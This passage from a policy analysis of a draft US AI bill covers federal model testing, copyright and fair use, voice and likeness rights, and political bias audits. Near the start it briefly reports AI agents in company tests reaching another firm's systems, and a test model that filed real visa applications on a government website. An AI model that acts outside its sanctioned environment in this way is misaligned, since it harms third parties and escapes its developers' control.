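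Title VI would have given the government little control over the July tests. Its ban on deployment covers releasing a system, selling it or otherwise providing access to it outside the developer's custody. The agents were running in OpenAI's own tests, at least some of them on an internal model, which is also the difficulty with Title VII. They reached Hugging Face's systems without OpenAI choosing to release anything, so the ban would not have applied, however dangerous the agents were.

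The duty to participate is wider and might have helped. If the internal model exceeded 10^26 operations and OpenAI intended it for commercial use, the Energy Department could have asked for its weights and tested it months earlier. Nobody outside OpenAI can be sure that the model exceeded that threshold. McCandlish reportedly said that reliance on the 10^26 threshold had left the incident outside regulation, but he acknowledged that Anthropic does not know other companies' training figures.

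Even then, a test of one agent in an empty environment might have missed the problem, because METR's investigators found that the agents achieved things together that they could not have achieved alone. Title VI also would not have required OpenAI to report the break-in afterward, since Blackburn had dropped the December outline's protocols and incident reporting for frontier developers.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a similar but smaller incident. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website. The model was supposed to fill out a practice form, but the form had failed to load. Anthropic had not released that model either.

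The definition also doesn't mention online access. Most people use chatbots through a website, while the model stays on the company's own servers. A company could argue that it hasn't deployed such a model because the model never leaves its custody. A court would probably reject this argument, because the words "provide access" would otherwise mean very little, but Congress could easily prevent the dispute by adding online access to the definition.

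### Existing federal tests

A center in the Commerce Department already tests some models before release under voluntary agreements with major developers. The tests cover national security risks, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The Biden administration started this work, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

Trump added a second route to federal testing on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, which Ropes & Gray (2026) called the administration's "first direct engagement" with testing frontier models before release. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring a model's hacking abilities and to decide which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models," according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). Participating developers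 give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before first releasing them to selected partners. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalized its testing framework in August but had not published it by September.

| | Executive Order 14409 | Title VI |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Voluntary | Compulsory |
| Agency in charge | National Security Agency, with others | Department of Energy |
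| Models covered | Those above a classified level of hacking ability | Those that took more than 10^26 operations to train |
| Risks tested | Cyberattacks | Loss of control, scheming, weaponization and others |
| Time for testing | Up to 30 days | No limit stated |
| Power to block a release over test results | None | None |

The order avoids the main weakness of Title VI's threshold because it selects models by what they can do, so an efficiently trained model could not escape selection by using less computing power. But the selection takes place in secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It proposed federally funded research centers as independent assessors.

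The administration became stricter in the autumn. After the visa incident, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies that they must disclose and remedy security incidents, as *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported. The statement named no penalties for companies that fail to comply, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). A few days later, the Force asked Emil Michael, a senior defense official, to design the reporting process. The demand may be hard to enforce because no statute backs it, but it covers incidents during testing, which Title VI does not require anyone to report.

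In June 2026 the administration also imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to end public access to a model, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). The power to remove a model from the market matters more to a company planning a release than anything in Title VI.

### The standards center and shared research computing

Title IX would establish the Commerce Department's testing center in law. At present, an administration can easily rename, reorganize or close it. The draft calls it the Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation, but the administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI.

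In April 2026 the center hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems perform. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which worried critics who want the center's findings to be independent. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House.

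The center is still working. On 24 November it asked for public comment on draft testing guidance, according to *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) from NIST, the standards institute that houses the center. A statute would make the center harder to close but could not guarantee a permanent director or protect the staff from political pressure.

Title IX would also create test facilities with the national laboratories, offer prizes for solving hard AI problems and support international work on standards. Under Title X, students, researchers, nonprofits and small businesses would share a pool of computing power and data called the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource. The National Science Foundation would oversee it, and federal agencies and companies would donate the resources. Academic researchers rarely have enough computing power to study large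 models closely, so the pool could let more people check AI companies' work. How many would depend on the size of the donations.

### Secrecy, delay and capacity

The most obvious objection to Title VI is that it would let the Energy Department collect the weights of every leading American model. Weights are among a lab's most valuable secrets, and a hostile government that stole them could run the model without its safeguards. Trump's June order, as quoted in NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026), promises confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property protections for models that companies share, but Title VI has no equivalent clause.

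Supporters can point out that the department already guards nuclear weapon designs, and that federal employees who leak trade secrets can go to prison. The department might also test models on the developers' premises, since Title VI lets it request weights but does not require it to. These are good answers, but keeping the weights in one collection would still attract spies, and involving outside assessors would increase the number of people who could leak them. Congress should at least copy the protections from Trump's order.

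Too much secrecy could also be a problem. Senator Hawley's office (2025) promised "real transparency" in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, but the companies would be transparent only to the government. Federal car-safety officials publish crash-test results, so buyers can compare cars. Title VI does not require the Energy Department to publish anything, so a hospital choosing between two AI systems might never learn that one had performed badly. A public summary could leave out results that should stay secret, such as instructions for making a weapon.

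Industry usually objects that testing would cause delays. When Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, the White House was already warning that regulation could slow innovation and help China, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). The concern is reasonable here because Title VI doesn't limit how long tests may take or specify whether each minor update to a model needs new ones. A limit like the June order's 30 days would remove most of the problem. That might be too short for a thorough study of a new model, but the department could continue testing after release.

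The concern that the government lacks the people and equipment to do the work is harder to answer. Taylor (2026), who set up the Commerce Department's center, argued in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that the ability to check AI systems is falling behind the systems themselves. Title VI would give the Energy Department three months to build a new program and contains no funding for it.

The Department of Energy has advantages over other agencies because its national laboratories run some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and employ many weapons experts. In 2023 Senator Luján's office, promoting a different testing bill, called it the only federal agency with the computing and data to build and test advanced AI. That wasn't an independent assessment, and AI companies have expanded enormously since then. The laboratories could probably judge whether a model helps someone build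 a nuclear weapon. They have less experience with AI agents that deceive their operators. Most people with that experience work for companies whose models the department would test or for small nonprofits like METR.

Some supporters of testing object that Title VI is too weak. Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress to require independent tests and to let the government block or delay releases that pose catastrophic risks. Senators later proposed similar powers. One reply is that the government should gather data before it sets a standard, because nobody yet knows which test results should disqualify a model. That argument was persuasive when Hawley introduced his bill in 2025, but it is less persuasive after the events of July 2026, because under Title VI a department that found a model attacking other companies' computers would have to write a report and let the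 release go ahead.

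## Copyright, voice and likeness

The March draft's main provisions for creators are in Titles XII to XV, which cover fair use, subpoenas for training records, provenance labels, and digital replicas of a person's voice or likeness.

Two invented people show how these titles would work together. Rosa is a country singer in Nashville who has published a memoir. Daniel runs a two-person company that makes a writing tutor for schools.

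### Title XV: no fair use for AI training

Copying a work without permission normally infringes its copyright, but fair use excuses some copying, such as quoting a novel in a review. Courts weigh four factors in each case: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. Under the first factor, they ask whether the use is "transformative," meaning it serves a new purpose and doesn't simply replace the original.

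Title XV would end this weighing for AI. Under the text from Senator Blackburn's office, unauthorized copying or "computational processing" of copyrighted works to train, fine-tune, develop or create AI "shall not constitute fair use." The fair use section of the Copyright Act does not currently rule out any type of use in advance.

The new rule has no exception for research, noncommercial projects or AI that doesn't generate content. A historian who trained a small model on 5,000 postwar novels to study how their dialogue changed would need permission for each novel still under copyright.

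Even if the draft takes away the fair use defense, processing that involved no copying would arguably remain lawful. Copyright law gives owners control over copying, adapting and distributing their works, but not over analyzing them, and taking away a defense does not create a new right. The loophole is small because nearly all training begins with copying the works onto the developer's computers.

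Title XV has no clause on past training. Courts usually presume that a new law does not create liability for past conduct, but they sometimes make an exception when an amendment clarifies what the law already meant. The draft labels its fair use rule a "clarification" in the heading, and copyright owners would surely cite that word in suits over existing models.

### How Title XV would treat a distilled model

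Daniel cannot afford to train a model from scratch, so he uses distillation, training a small model on the answers of a larger one. He sends 200,000 questions about writing to a large model whose license allows distillation, and trains his tutor on the replies. The large model's developer had trained it on millions of unlicensed books, including Rosa's memoir. Daniel has never had a copy of any of these books.

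Title XV would presume that his model incorporates copyrighted material anyway. To overcome the presumption, he would have to prove one of two things:

- he developed the model using only authorized materials
- his model neither contains nor can reproduce any copyrighted expression from the larger model's training data

He would need "clear and convincing" evidence, meaning evidence that his claim is highly probable. That is a stricter standard than claimants face under Title VII.

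The first option is hopeless if the "materials" include the books behind the answers. The second would require Daniel to know which books the other company used, and companies often keep that secret. Even with a list, he would have to prove a negative about millions of books. He could show that his tutor cannot continue Rosa's memoir from its opening lines, but her lawyer could ask about all the prompts he had not tried.

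The presumption would often be wrong. A small model trained on advice about topic sentences probably contains little or none of Rosa's memoir, because it never processed the memoir and has limited capacity to memorize.

The draft does not specify the penalty for "incorporating" copyrighted material, but Rosa would presumably argue that the tutor is an unauthorized copy. Copyright law generally allows damages of $750 to $30,000 per work if the owner registered it in time. If 10,000 authors each sued Daniel over one registered book, the usual minimum would be $7.5 million. A court could award as little as $200 per book, or $2 million in total, if he had no reason to know of the infringement, but even that would probably close his company.

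Without some rule of this kind, a company could train a model on pirated books, distill it into a smaller one, delete the larger model and sell the smaller one. Congress could prevent this with a narrower rule that applies the presumption only to developers who controlled the larger model or knew how its maker had trained it.

The presumption would affect large developers too. It covers any AI created even partly through "inference, distillation, or similar processes," which would probably include any model trained on some AI-generated text. Training on such text is now common, so this seemingly narrow rule could apply to much of the industry.

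### Liability for what a model writes

Under Title XV, AI output that "reproduces or derives from" copyrighted works would infringe copyright. If Daniel's tutor recited a page of Rosa's memoir, existing law would probably give her a claim. The phrase "derives from" is the problem, because in an everyday sense everything a model writes derives from its training data.

A court would probably interpret the phrase using the established concept of a derivative work, such as a translation or a film adaptation, which must borrow the author's expression and not just her facts or style. Daniel's tutor would then not infringe by explaining how Rosa builds suspense. But the draft doesn't define the phrase, so a cautious company might block requests the law allows.

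The clause also omits the words "without permission," so on a literal reading, an AI translation of the memoir would infringe even if Rosa had ordered it. That is surely a mistake, since the draft's next section, which denies copyright protection to AI-made derivative works, applies only to unauthorized ones. It is less clear whether a chatbot could still quote two sentences of the memoir in a book review, as a human critic can, because the clause is in the fair use section but does not mention that section's four factors.

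### Title XIII: subpoenas for training records

Authors who suspect that a company trained a model on their work often cannot prove it. Title XIII, the TRAIN Act, would let them ask the clerk of any federal district court for a subpoena ordering the developer of a generative model to hand over copies of their works that it used, or records that identify those works with certainty. They would not have to file a lawsuit first.

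Rosa would have to swear in writing that she believes in good faith that the developer trained on her work, that she wants the records to find out whether it did, and that she will use them only to protect her rights. The draft calls for a "subjective" good faith belief, so she would have to be sincere but would not need to show that her suspicion was reasonable. If the paperwork was in order, the clerk would have to issue the subpoena without a judge reviewing her reasons. She could request records only about her own works and could not share them without authorization. A court could punish a request made in bad faith.

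If the developer failed to comply with the subpoena, courts would presume that it had copied Rosa's work unless it proved otherwise. To win an infringement suit, Rosa must show that she owns the copyright and that the defendant copied her work. The presumption would establish the copying, and Title XV would remove the usual defense.

The TRAIN Act would not require developers to keep training records. A company that had collected billions of web pages might honestly be unable to tell Rosa whether her memoir was among them, and could then face the presumption. The title also does not limit the cost of answering thousands of requests. Congress could require developers to keep good records for new projects and have copyright owners pay a modest fee for searches. This would help honest developers without protecting those who would rather not know what is in their training data.

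### Title XIV: labels that travel with a work

Title XIV covers labels that carry machine-readable data about a piece of content's origin and any later changes to it. The Commerce Department would work with companies on voluntary standards for these labels and for detecting AI-generated content. Starting two years after enactment, companies selling tools mainly meant for creating or altering content would have to let users attach labels and would have to make those labels hard to remove.

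Users could choose not to attach these labels. Someone making a fake video of a senator would leave the label off, so Title XIV would be better at verifying authentic content than at exposing fakes.

The draft would bar large platforms from removing labels or separating them from the content, except for security research. The ban would cover platforms with at least $50 million in annual revenue, or at least 25 million monthly users in at least three of the previous 12 months. Others would break the law only if they knowingly tampered with a label as part of an unfair or deceptive practice. The draft has no privacy exception, so a platform that deletes location data from uploaded photos to protect users might have to stop if the label included the location.

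The provision that matters most to creators would require consent for AI training. If Rosa attached a label to her recordings, nobody could knowingly use them to train AI for a commercial purpose without getting her express, informed consent and meeting her terms, including payment. The same would apply if a company knew, or should have known, that someone had unlawfully removed the label.

Title XIV overlaps with Title XV but has some advantages for creators. US authors generally must register a copyright before suing, whereas Title XIV requires only a label on the work. A creator could sue for her losses and legal fees, and the FTC and state attorneys general could also enforce the rule. Because the rule is separate from copyright law, developers could not claim fair use as a defense. If Congress dropped Title XV, Title XIV could still require consent for a large share of new work.

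### What the courts have decided

American judges have reached different conclusions about AI training, partly because the companies did different things.

| Case | What the company did | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (Delaware, February 2025; appeals court, September 2026) | Trained a legal search engine on a competitor's summaries | Not fair use |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* (California, June 2025) | Trained language models on books and kept a library of pirated copies | Training was fair use, building the pirated library was not |
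| *Kadrey v. Meta* (California, June 2025) | Trained language models on books | Fair use, on the evidence the authors presented |
| *In re OpenAI* (New York) | Trained language models on books and news articles | No ruling on fair use by early December 2026 |

The series began with *Ross*, a 2025 decision that the law firm Jenner & Block's *Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use* identified as the first by a US court to apply the fair use doctrine to AI training data. Ross Intelligence was a startup that competed with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. Westlaw's editors write "headnotes," short summaries of the legal points in court opinions. Ross's contractors used thousands of these headnotes to write about 25,000 practice memos, each with a legal question and several passages from opinions, graded by how well they answered the question. Ross trained its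 search engine on these memos.

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, upheld the ruling against Ross over 2,243 headnotes. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case." Ross had argued that its users never saw a headnote, only passages from public court opinions. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, the court looked past this intermediate step to the product's ultimate purpose. Both companies used headnotes to help people find relevant law, and Ross wanted to replace Westlaw. Ross could have written its own questions from about ten million free court opinions. It used the headnotes because that was easier, and the judges did not accept this as a justification.

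The court noted that Ross's system was not generative, since it only returned existing text. Lawyers still expect parties in other AI cases to test its reasoning soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Madigan (2026) wrote *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticized the court's treatment of fair use and of merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea.

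Ross asked the full Third Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the three judges had "asked the wrong question" at every turn, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. The court refused on 2 December, and Ross's lawyers plan to go to the Supreme Court, according to *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (Faisal, 2026). The justices take only a small share of the cases brought to them.

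The two California rulings came from trial courts and favored developers on training itself. In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated ones was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) explained. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the deal in July 2026, according to Mills's *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (2026). Anthropic's legal exposure came from the piracy, though the settlement is sometimes treated as the price of training without a license.

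In *Kadrey*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had produced too little evidence of market harm. He suggested that authors with better evidence would often win, since AI could flood the market with competing books. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stressed that both decisions depended on the facts of each case. It also cited the US Copyright Office's May 2025 conclusion that some training may be fair use and some may not.

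The New York case could matter more than any of these. Judge Sidney Stein is handling combined suits by authors and news organizations against OpenAI and Microsoft. Both sides have asked him to rule without a trial, and on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders (Hendrix, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, 2026). OpenAI argued in a filing that its expert found only 24 word-for-word copies in 20 million chats (PayAuthors, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*, 2026). The publishers replied that neither training on their articles nor retrieving them to answer users' questions is fair use (PayAuthors, *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment*, 2026).

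If Judge Stein followed the reasoning in *Ross*, the rarity of exact copies would help OpenAI less than it hopes, because Ross's product never showed users a headnote. But the Third Circuit's decision does not bind him, and ChatGPT has many purposes that a newspaper does not. He must follow a 2015 ruling by the federal appeals court for New York, which allowed Google to scan millions of books to make them searchable.

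### Have courts made clear that AI companies need licenses?

Courts had not made this clear by April 2026, when Blackburn announced the recording industry's support for her draft, though the industry maintains that they have. The only appellate argument, in *Ross*, had not yet taken place, and both rulings on large language models had found the training at issue to be fair use.

The claim is more plausible now that an appeals court has rejected fair use for a company that trained AI to compete with the source of its training material. It also holds for pirated libraries after Judge Alsup's ruling. But no American appeals court has decided whether training a generative model requires a license. The recording industry is still arguing the question in court. Hendrix reported that its trade group, the RIAA, filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs in New York. Creators would have much less need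 for Title XV if the law were already clear.

### The developers' case and the creators' reply

Developers' main legal argument is that training resembles reading. A person who learns to write by studying a thousand novels owes the novelists only the price of the books. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a technology trade group told Judge Stein that developers analyze works during training and do not copy them to consume or distribute them. The federal government also backed fair use in the case, consistent with the administration's view that training is lawful.

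Creators answer that a human reader usually buys or borrows the book and cannot quickly produce a thousand competing ones. The analogy is also weaker for companies that used pirated copies, since learning from a stolen book does not excuse the theft. But copyright has never protected writers from competitors who learned from their work, however many there are. The dispute is over whether the scale and speed of AI should change that principle, which is a question for Congress at least as much as for judges.

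The second argument is cost. The news publishers in New York assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to Rijo. If each counted separately at the usual $750 minimum, damages would total $8.1 billion. Negotiating in advance would be cheaper per work, but a developer would have to find millions of owners, many of them dead or unaware that they own anything. The biggest companies could manage this by signing contracts with large publishers, but Daniel could not. Title XV might therefore protect the leading AI companies from new competitors.

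Creators reply that a market for licenses can work. Hendrix reported that a brief by the Creative Artists Agency and the Human Consent Foundation, which the actor Cate Blanchett joined, made this argument to Judge Stein. The argument would be more persuasive if Blackburn had kept the December outline's proposal to let owners license their works as a group. A small company like Daniel's could then have bought permission in one place, and Rosa would have had a realistic way to get paid.

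Developers also warn that licensing would slow American companies while Chinese ones trained on whatever they liked. *ROSS Says Anthropic Case Supports 3rd Circ. IP Appeal* (Lidgett, 2026) reports that Ross made a related argument in March, linking AI training to national security. The concern is real because US copyright law generally does not cover copying done abroad, and companies could move their training to countries with looser rules, such as Japan. But AI companies pay for chips, electricity and engineers, and few people think that competition with China entitles them to get those for free. If training data is a matter of national security, the government could help pay for it.

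Creators are also divided. The Authors Guild is suing OpenAI, while Authors Alliance and the writer Kevin Kelly support its fair use defense. According to Rijo, the Wikimedia Foundation took a middle position in New York, arguing that training is probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in a chatbot's answers probably is not. Title XV does not make that distinction. A law that did would target the outputs most likely to replace a creator's work and would not affect the historian with her novels.

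### Title XII: a right in one's own voice and face

Copyright does not protect a voice. A stranger who uses AI to imitate Rosa's voice in a new song and posts it on a video site may not have copied any of her recordings or lyrics. Title XII, the NO FAKES Act, would give every person, famous or not, a federal right to authorize digital replicas of themselves. These are new, highly realistic imitations that people can readily identify as that person.

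Rosa could license the right but not sell it outright during her lifetime. A license could last up to ten years and would have to describe the intended uses. For minors, the limit would be five years, and a court would have to approve the license. These limits would not apply to licenses under union agreements that cover digital replicas. After Rosa's death, her heirs would hold the right for ten years and could renew it for up to 70 years after her death if they kept using her voice or likeness publicly.

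Liability would depend on each party's role and knowledge:

- **The stranger** would be liable if he knew that Rosa had not authorized the replica or deliberately avoided finding out. He would owe $5,000 per work, or her losses plus his profits if that came to more. Labeling the song as AI-generated would be no defense.
- **The video site** would be liable only after receiving a valid notice or court order, or deliberately avoiding one. It would have to take the song down as soon as feasible and remove later uploads that matched its digital fingerprint.
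- **The toolmaker** would be liable if it designed its product mainly to imitate specific people without permission, marketed it that way, or sold a product with little other commercial use. A general voice-cloning service would usually be safe.

A site that made no good faith effort to comply could owe $5,000 for each copy or display, up to $750,000 per work. If every view counted as a display, the site would reach the maximum after 150 views. Rosa's record label could also sue if it had an exclusive contract with her.

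The exception for general tools protects useful products, such as software that restores a patient's lost voice. It also means the company whose software made the imitation might owe Rosa nothing, even if thousands of its customers were cloning singers' voices.

Title XII exempts news, commentary, criticism, satire, parody and fleeting uses. It also exempts documentaries and biographical works, including partly fictional ones, unless they create the false impression that the person took part. A film about Rosa could therefore recreate her face, but a cloned song on its soundtrack would usually need permission. None of these exceptions would cover sexually explicit replicas.

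A platform that receives a complaint about a parody would have to judge quickly whether the exception applies. If it reasonably but wrongly decided that the material was not a replica, it would owe only actual damages, but that protection does not clearly cover a mistake about parody, so removing the clip would be safer. Under existing copyright law, a user can object to a takedown, and the platform can normally restore the material unless the complainant sues. Title XII would protect a platform from liability for restoring a clip only if the uploader sued within 14 days, which few amateur comedians could afford to do.

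The draft discourages false complaints by making the complainant liable for at least $25,000 per notice, though an uploader would still need a lawyer to collect the money. This would apply to anyone who knowingly made a false complaint or failed to review the material in good faith.

States could keep their existing digital replica laws, so Tennessee's ELVIS Act would survive. Title XII would mostly prevent states from creating new rights over replicas in expressive works such as songs and films, but states could still pass laws on sexually explicit and election-related fakes.

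## Political bias audits, job reports and data center costs

Titles VIII and XVI of the March draft address political bias in AI systems. Title II would require employers to report the jobs that AI eliminates and creates, and Title XI would try to keep data centers' power costs off other people's electricity bills.

### Google's Gemma and the complaint behind the audits

A few months before she released the draft, Blackburn was the subject of a false story generated by AI. On 30 October 2025 she wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about Gemma, a Google model that developers can download and adapt. When asked whether anyone had accused her of rape, Gemma had generated an account in which a fictitious state trooper accused her of sexual misconduct during a 1987 campaign for the state senate. No such accusation exists, and Blackburn ran for that seat in 1998. The links Gemma gave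 as evidence led to error pages or unrelated articles.

Within days, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. The company said the site was for developers and that it had never intended Gemma to answer the public's factual questions. Developers could still use the model through Google's programming interface.

At a Senate hearing that week, a Google executive had called such "hallucinations" a known problem that the company was working to reduce. Blackburn replied in her letter that they were defamation and part of a wider bias against conservatives. She also cited Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who had sued Google over false statements about him.

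Two cases can show that a model is unreliable, but not that it is biased. Chatbot answers have falsely accused all sorts of people of crimes. In 2023 ChatGPT generated a false claim that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery that he had actually helped expose. Testing Blackburn's claim would require asking the same question about many politicians from each party and comparing how often the answers contained fabrications.

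### Title VIII: yearly audits for political bias

Title VIII would require each provider of a "high-risk" AI system to undergo an independent audit every year for discrimination based on viewpoint or political affiliation. Under the text from Senator Blackburn's office, the provider would have to give the auditor all relevant information and access to relevant networks and systems. The provider would then have 180 days to report the results to the FTC, but Title VIII does not require anyone to publish them.

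A system is high-risk if the setting where people use it creates a significant risk to health, safety, rights or economic security. The draft mentions education, employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and lets the FTC decide which systems are high-risk. A chatbot that suggests recipes would probably not be high-risk, but the same chatbot might be if a school used it to grade essays.

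The audit would be fairly simple for a system that screens job applicants. An auditor could submit 1,000 pairs of résumés that are identical except that one lists a post in the College Republicans and the other lists the same post in the College Democrats. If the system recommended 412 of the Democrats and 350 of the Republicans, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference.

Essay grading is a harder case because the draft does not define "viewpoint discrimination" for private AI systems. The term comes from First Amendment law, where it means that the government favors one side of a debate. If a system gives a low mark to an essay arguing that vaccines contain tracking chips, an auditor could call this viewpoint discrimination or accurate grading.

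The draft also does not define "provider." If a school district buys an essay grader from a startup that built it on a large company's model, the district, the startup or the large company might be responsible for the audit. Title VII's terms, "developer" and "deployer," would have been clearer.

The FTC could seek fines of more than $50,000 per violation, but only for failing to carry out Title VIII's procedures. A company could be fined for skipping the audit even if its system were fair. The title does not prohibit the discrimination that auditors would look for, so a company whose system marked down every Republican would comply if it filed its report on time. Senator Blackburn's office says in its summary that the audits would "prevent" discrimination, but under the bill text auditors would only have to "detect" it.

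Some of that discrimination is legal. Federal employment law does not generally stop private employers from considering an applicant's politics, although some state laws do. To stop AI systems from rejecting applicants for their politics, Congress would need to prohibit the practice directly.

Title VIII would also require covered entities, meaning AI developers and users above the FTC's thresholds, to give "all personnel" yearly ethics training on high-risk AI, using an FTC curriculum. A supermarket chain that used AI to order stock might have to train every cashier.

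These provisions would have done little about Gemma. A model on a website for developers probably would not count as high-risk, and an auditor looking for political discrimination would have no reason to object to a model that invented scandals about both parties equally often.

### How researchers measure political slant

The easiest way to measure a model's politics is to give it a multiple-choice political quiz. But Röttger and colleagues found in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) that models gave different answers when they could respond freely than when they were forced to choose. Small changes in wording also affected the results. Few people ask a chatbot to agree or disagree with 62 statements, so a quiz score may be a poor guide to what users see.

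Another method is to ask users. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall collected about 180,000 judgments from 10,007 Americans, who rated answers by 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, respondents saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Both Democrats and Republicans saw a left-wing slant, but Republicans saw a larger one. Instructing the models to be neutral made their answers seem less slanted. However, the study measured perceptions, and people can see an accurate answer as slanted if they dislike it.

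Röttger and colleagues used more realistic requests in *IssueBench* (2025). They combined 212 political issues with thousands of templates for ordinary writing tasks, such as drafting a blog post, to produce 2.49 million prompts. The models they tested had similar biases, and on a subset of issues all of them were closer to Democratic voters' opinions than to Republican voters' opinions.

AI companies have published their own tests, with more favorable results. In November 2025 Anthropic released a test with 1,350 pairs of requests for the same kind of help from opposite political positions. A model scores well if, for example, it writes essays for and against a policy equally readily and in equal detail. Another AI model graded the responses.

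| Model | Share of pairs handled evenly |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 66% |

OpenAI had published a different test a month earlier, with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, ranging from neutral questions to emotionally charged ones from the left and right. Its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors, and strongly worded liberal prompts drew more biased answers than strongly worded conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's actual responses showed signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so that figure would be low even if the political answers were often slanted.

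These studies give Blackburn's complaint some support. Several methods showed a lean to the left, although its size depended heavily on the method and companies seem able to reduce it. But the companies have since replaced the models tested, and the studies examined what chatbots write rather than whom a hiring system rejects. They therefore give little evidence about the systems most likely to need an audit under Title VIII.

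### Viewpoint audits and the First Amendment

Critics can argue that the government should not check private speech for political balance. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media laws in Texas and Florida, the Supreme Court wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance." Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers are the company's speech. If they are, an order to make them more balanced would probably be unconstitutional.

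Supporters can reply that Title VIII would only require companies to gather and report information. A company that disagreed with its audit would not have to change anything. Courts also give the government more room to require factual disclosures in commerce than to dictate opinions.

That reply is weaker than it sounds. Later in 2024 the federal appeals court for the western states blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and extremism. The state had not ordered them to remove any posts, but the judges concluded that the reports forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects. A finding that a model discriminates against conservatives is at least as controversial. The FTC can also investigate companies for other reasons, so a company might change its model's answers just to avoid sending the agency an embarrassing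 report.

The objection is much weaker for systems that make decisions about people. An employer that rejects an applicant is not usually expressing an opinion, and governments have long regulated discrimination in hiring. Congress could avoid most of the constitutional risk by limiting the audits to decisions about jobs, school admissions, policing and similar matters, and excluding what chatbots write.

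### Title XVI: language models for federal agencies

Title XVI applies only to models that the government buys. Agencies could buy a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, only if its maker developed it according to "unbiased artificial intelligence principles." These include truthfulness, historical accuracy, admitting uncertainty, ideological neutrality and nonpartisanship. The model must not manipulate answers in favor of "an ideological dogma, such as diversity, equity, and inclusion," and its maker must not deliberately build in partisan judgments that users didn't ask for and can't readily see.

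Trump's July 2025 order already imposes similar requirements, and the administration was carrying it out. Title XVI's main effect would be to make the requirements harder to undo, since a later president could revoke the order in a day, but repealing the title would take another act of Congress.

The draft's rules are more flexible than the slogan "woke AI" suggests. Within 120 days, the White House budget office would have to issue guidance that allows for technical limitations and makes appropriate exceptions for national security systems. A vendor could show that its model meets the rules on neutrality and partisanship by disclosing its standing instructions, specifications or test results, so being open about the model's ideological judgments might be enough to satisfy the neutrality requirement. That seems sensible, because nobody has found a test of perfect neutrality.

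New contracts would have to make the vendor pay for removing a model if the agency ended the contract over a violation. The vendor would first get a reasonable time to fix the problem.

The First Amendment gives the government more freedom here, because a buyer can specify what it wants. However, the draft requires neutrality but gives only one example of a dogma, one that conservatives oppose. An official could enforce the rule against left-wing slant and ignore right-wing slant without departing far from the text.

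The word "developed" could also extend the rule beyond government. Companies usually train one model and sell it to everyone, so a company that wanted federal contracts might change how it trains the model the public uses. A rule that covered only how the government's version behaves would raise fewer concerns.

### Title II: counting the jobs AI affects

Title II would require every publicly traded company and federal agency to send the Labor Department a report within 30 days of the end of each quarter. The report would cover four kinds of change in the United States:

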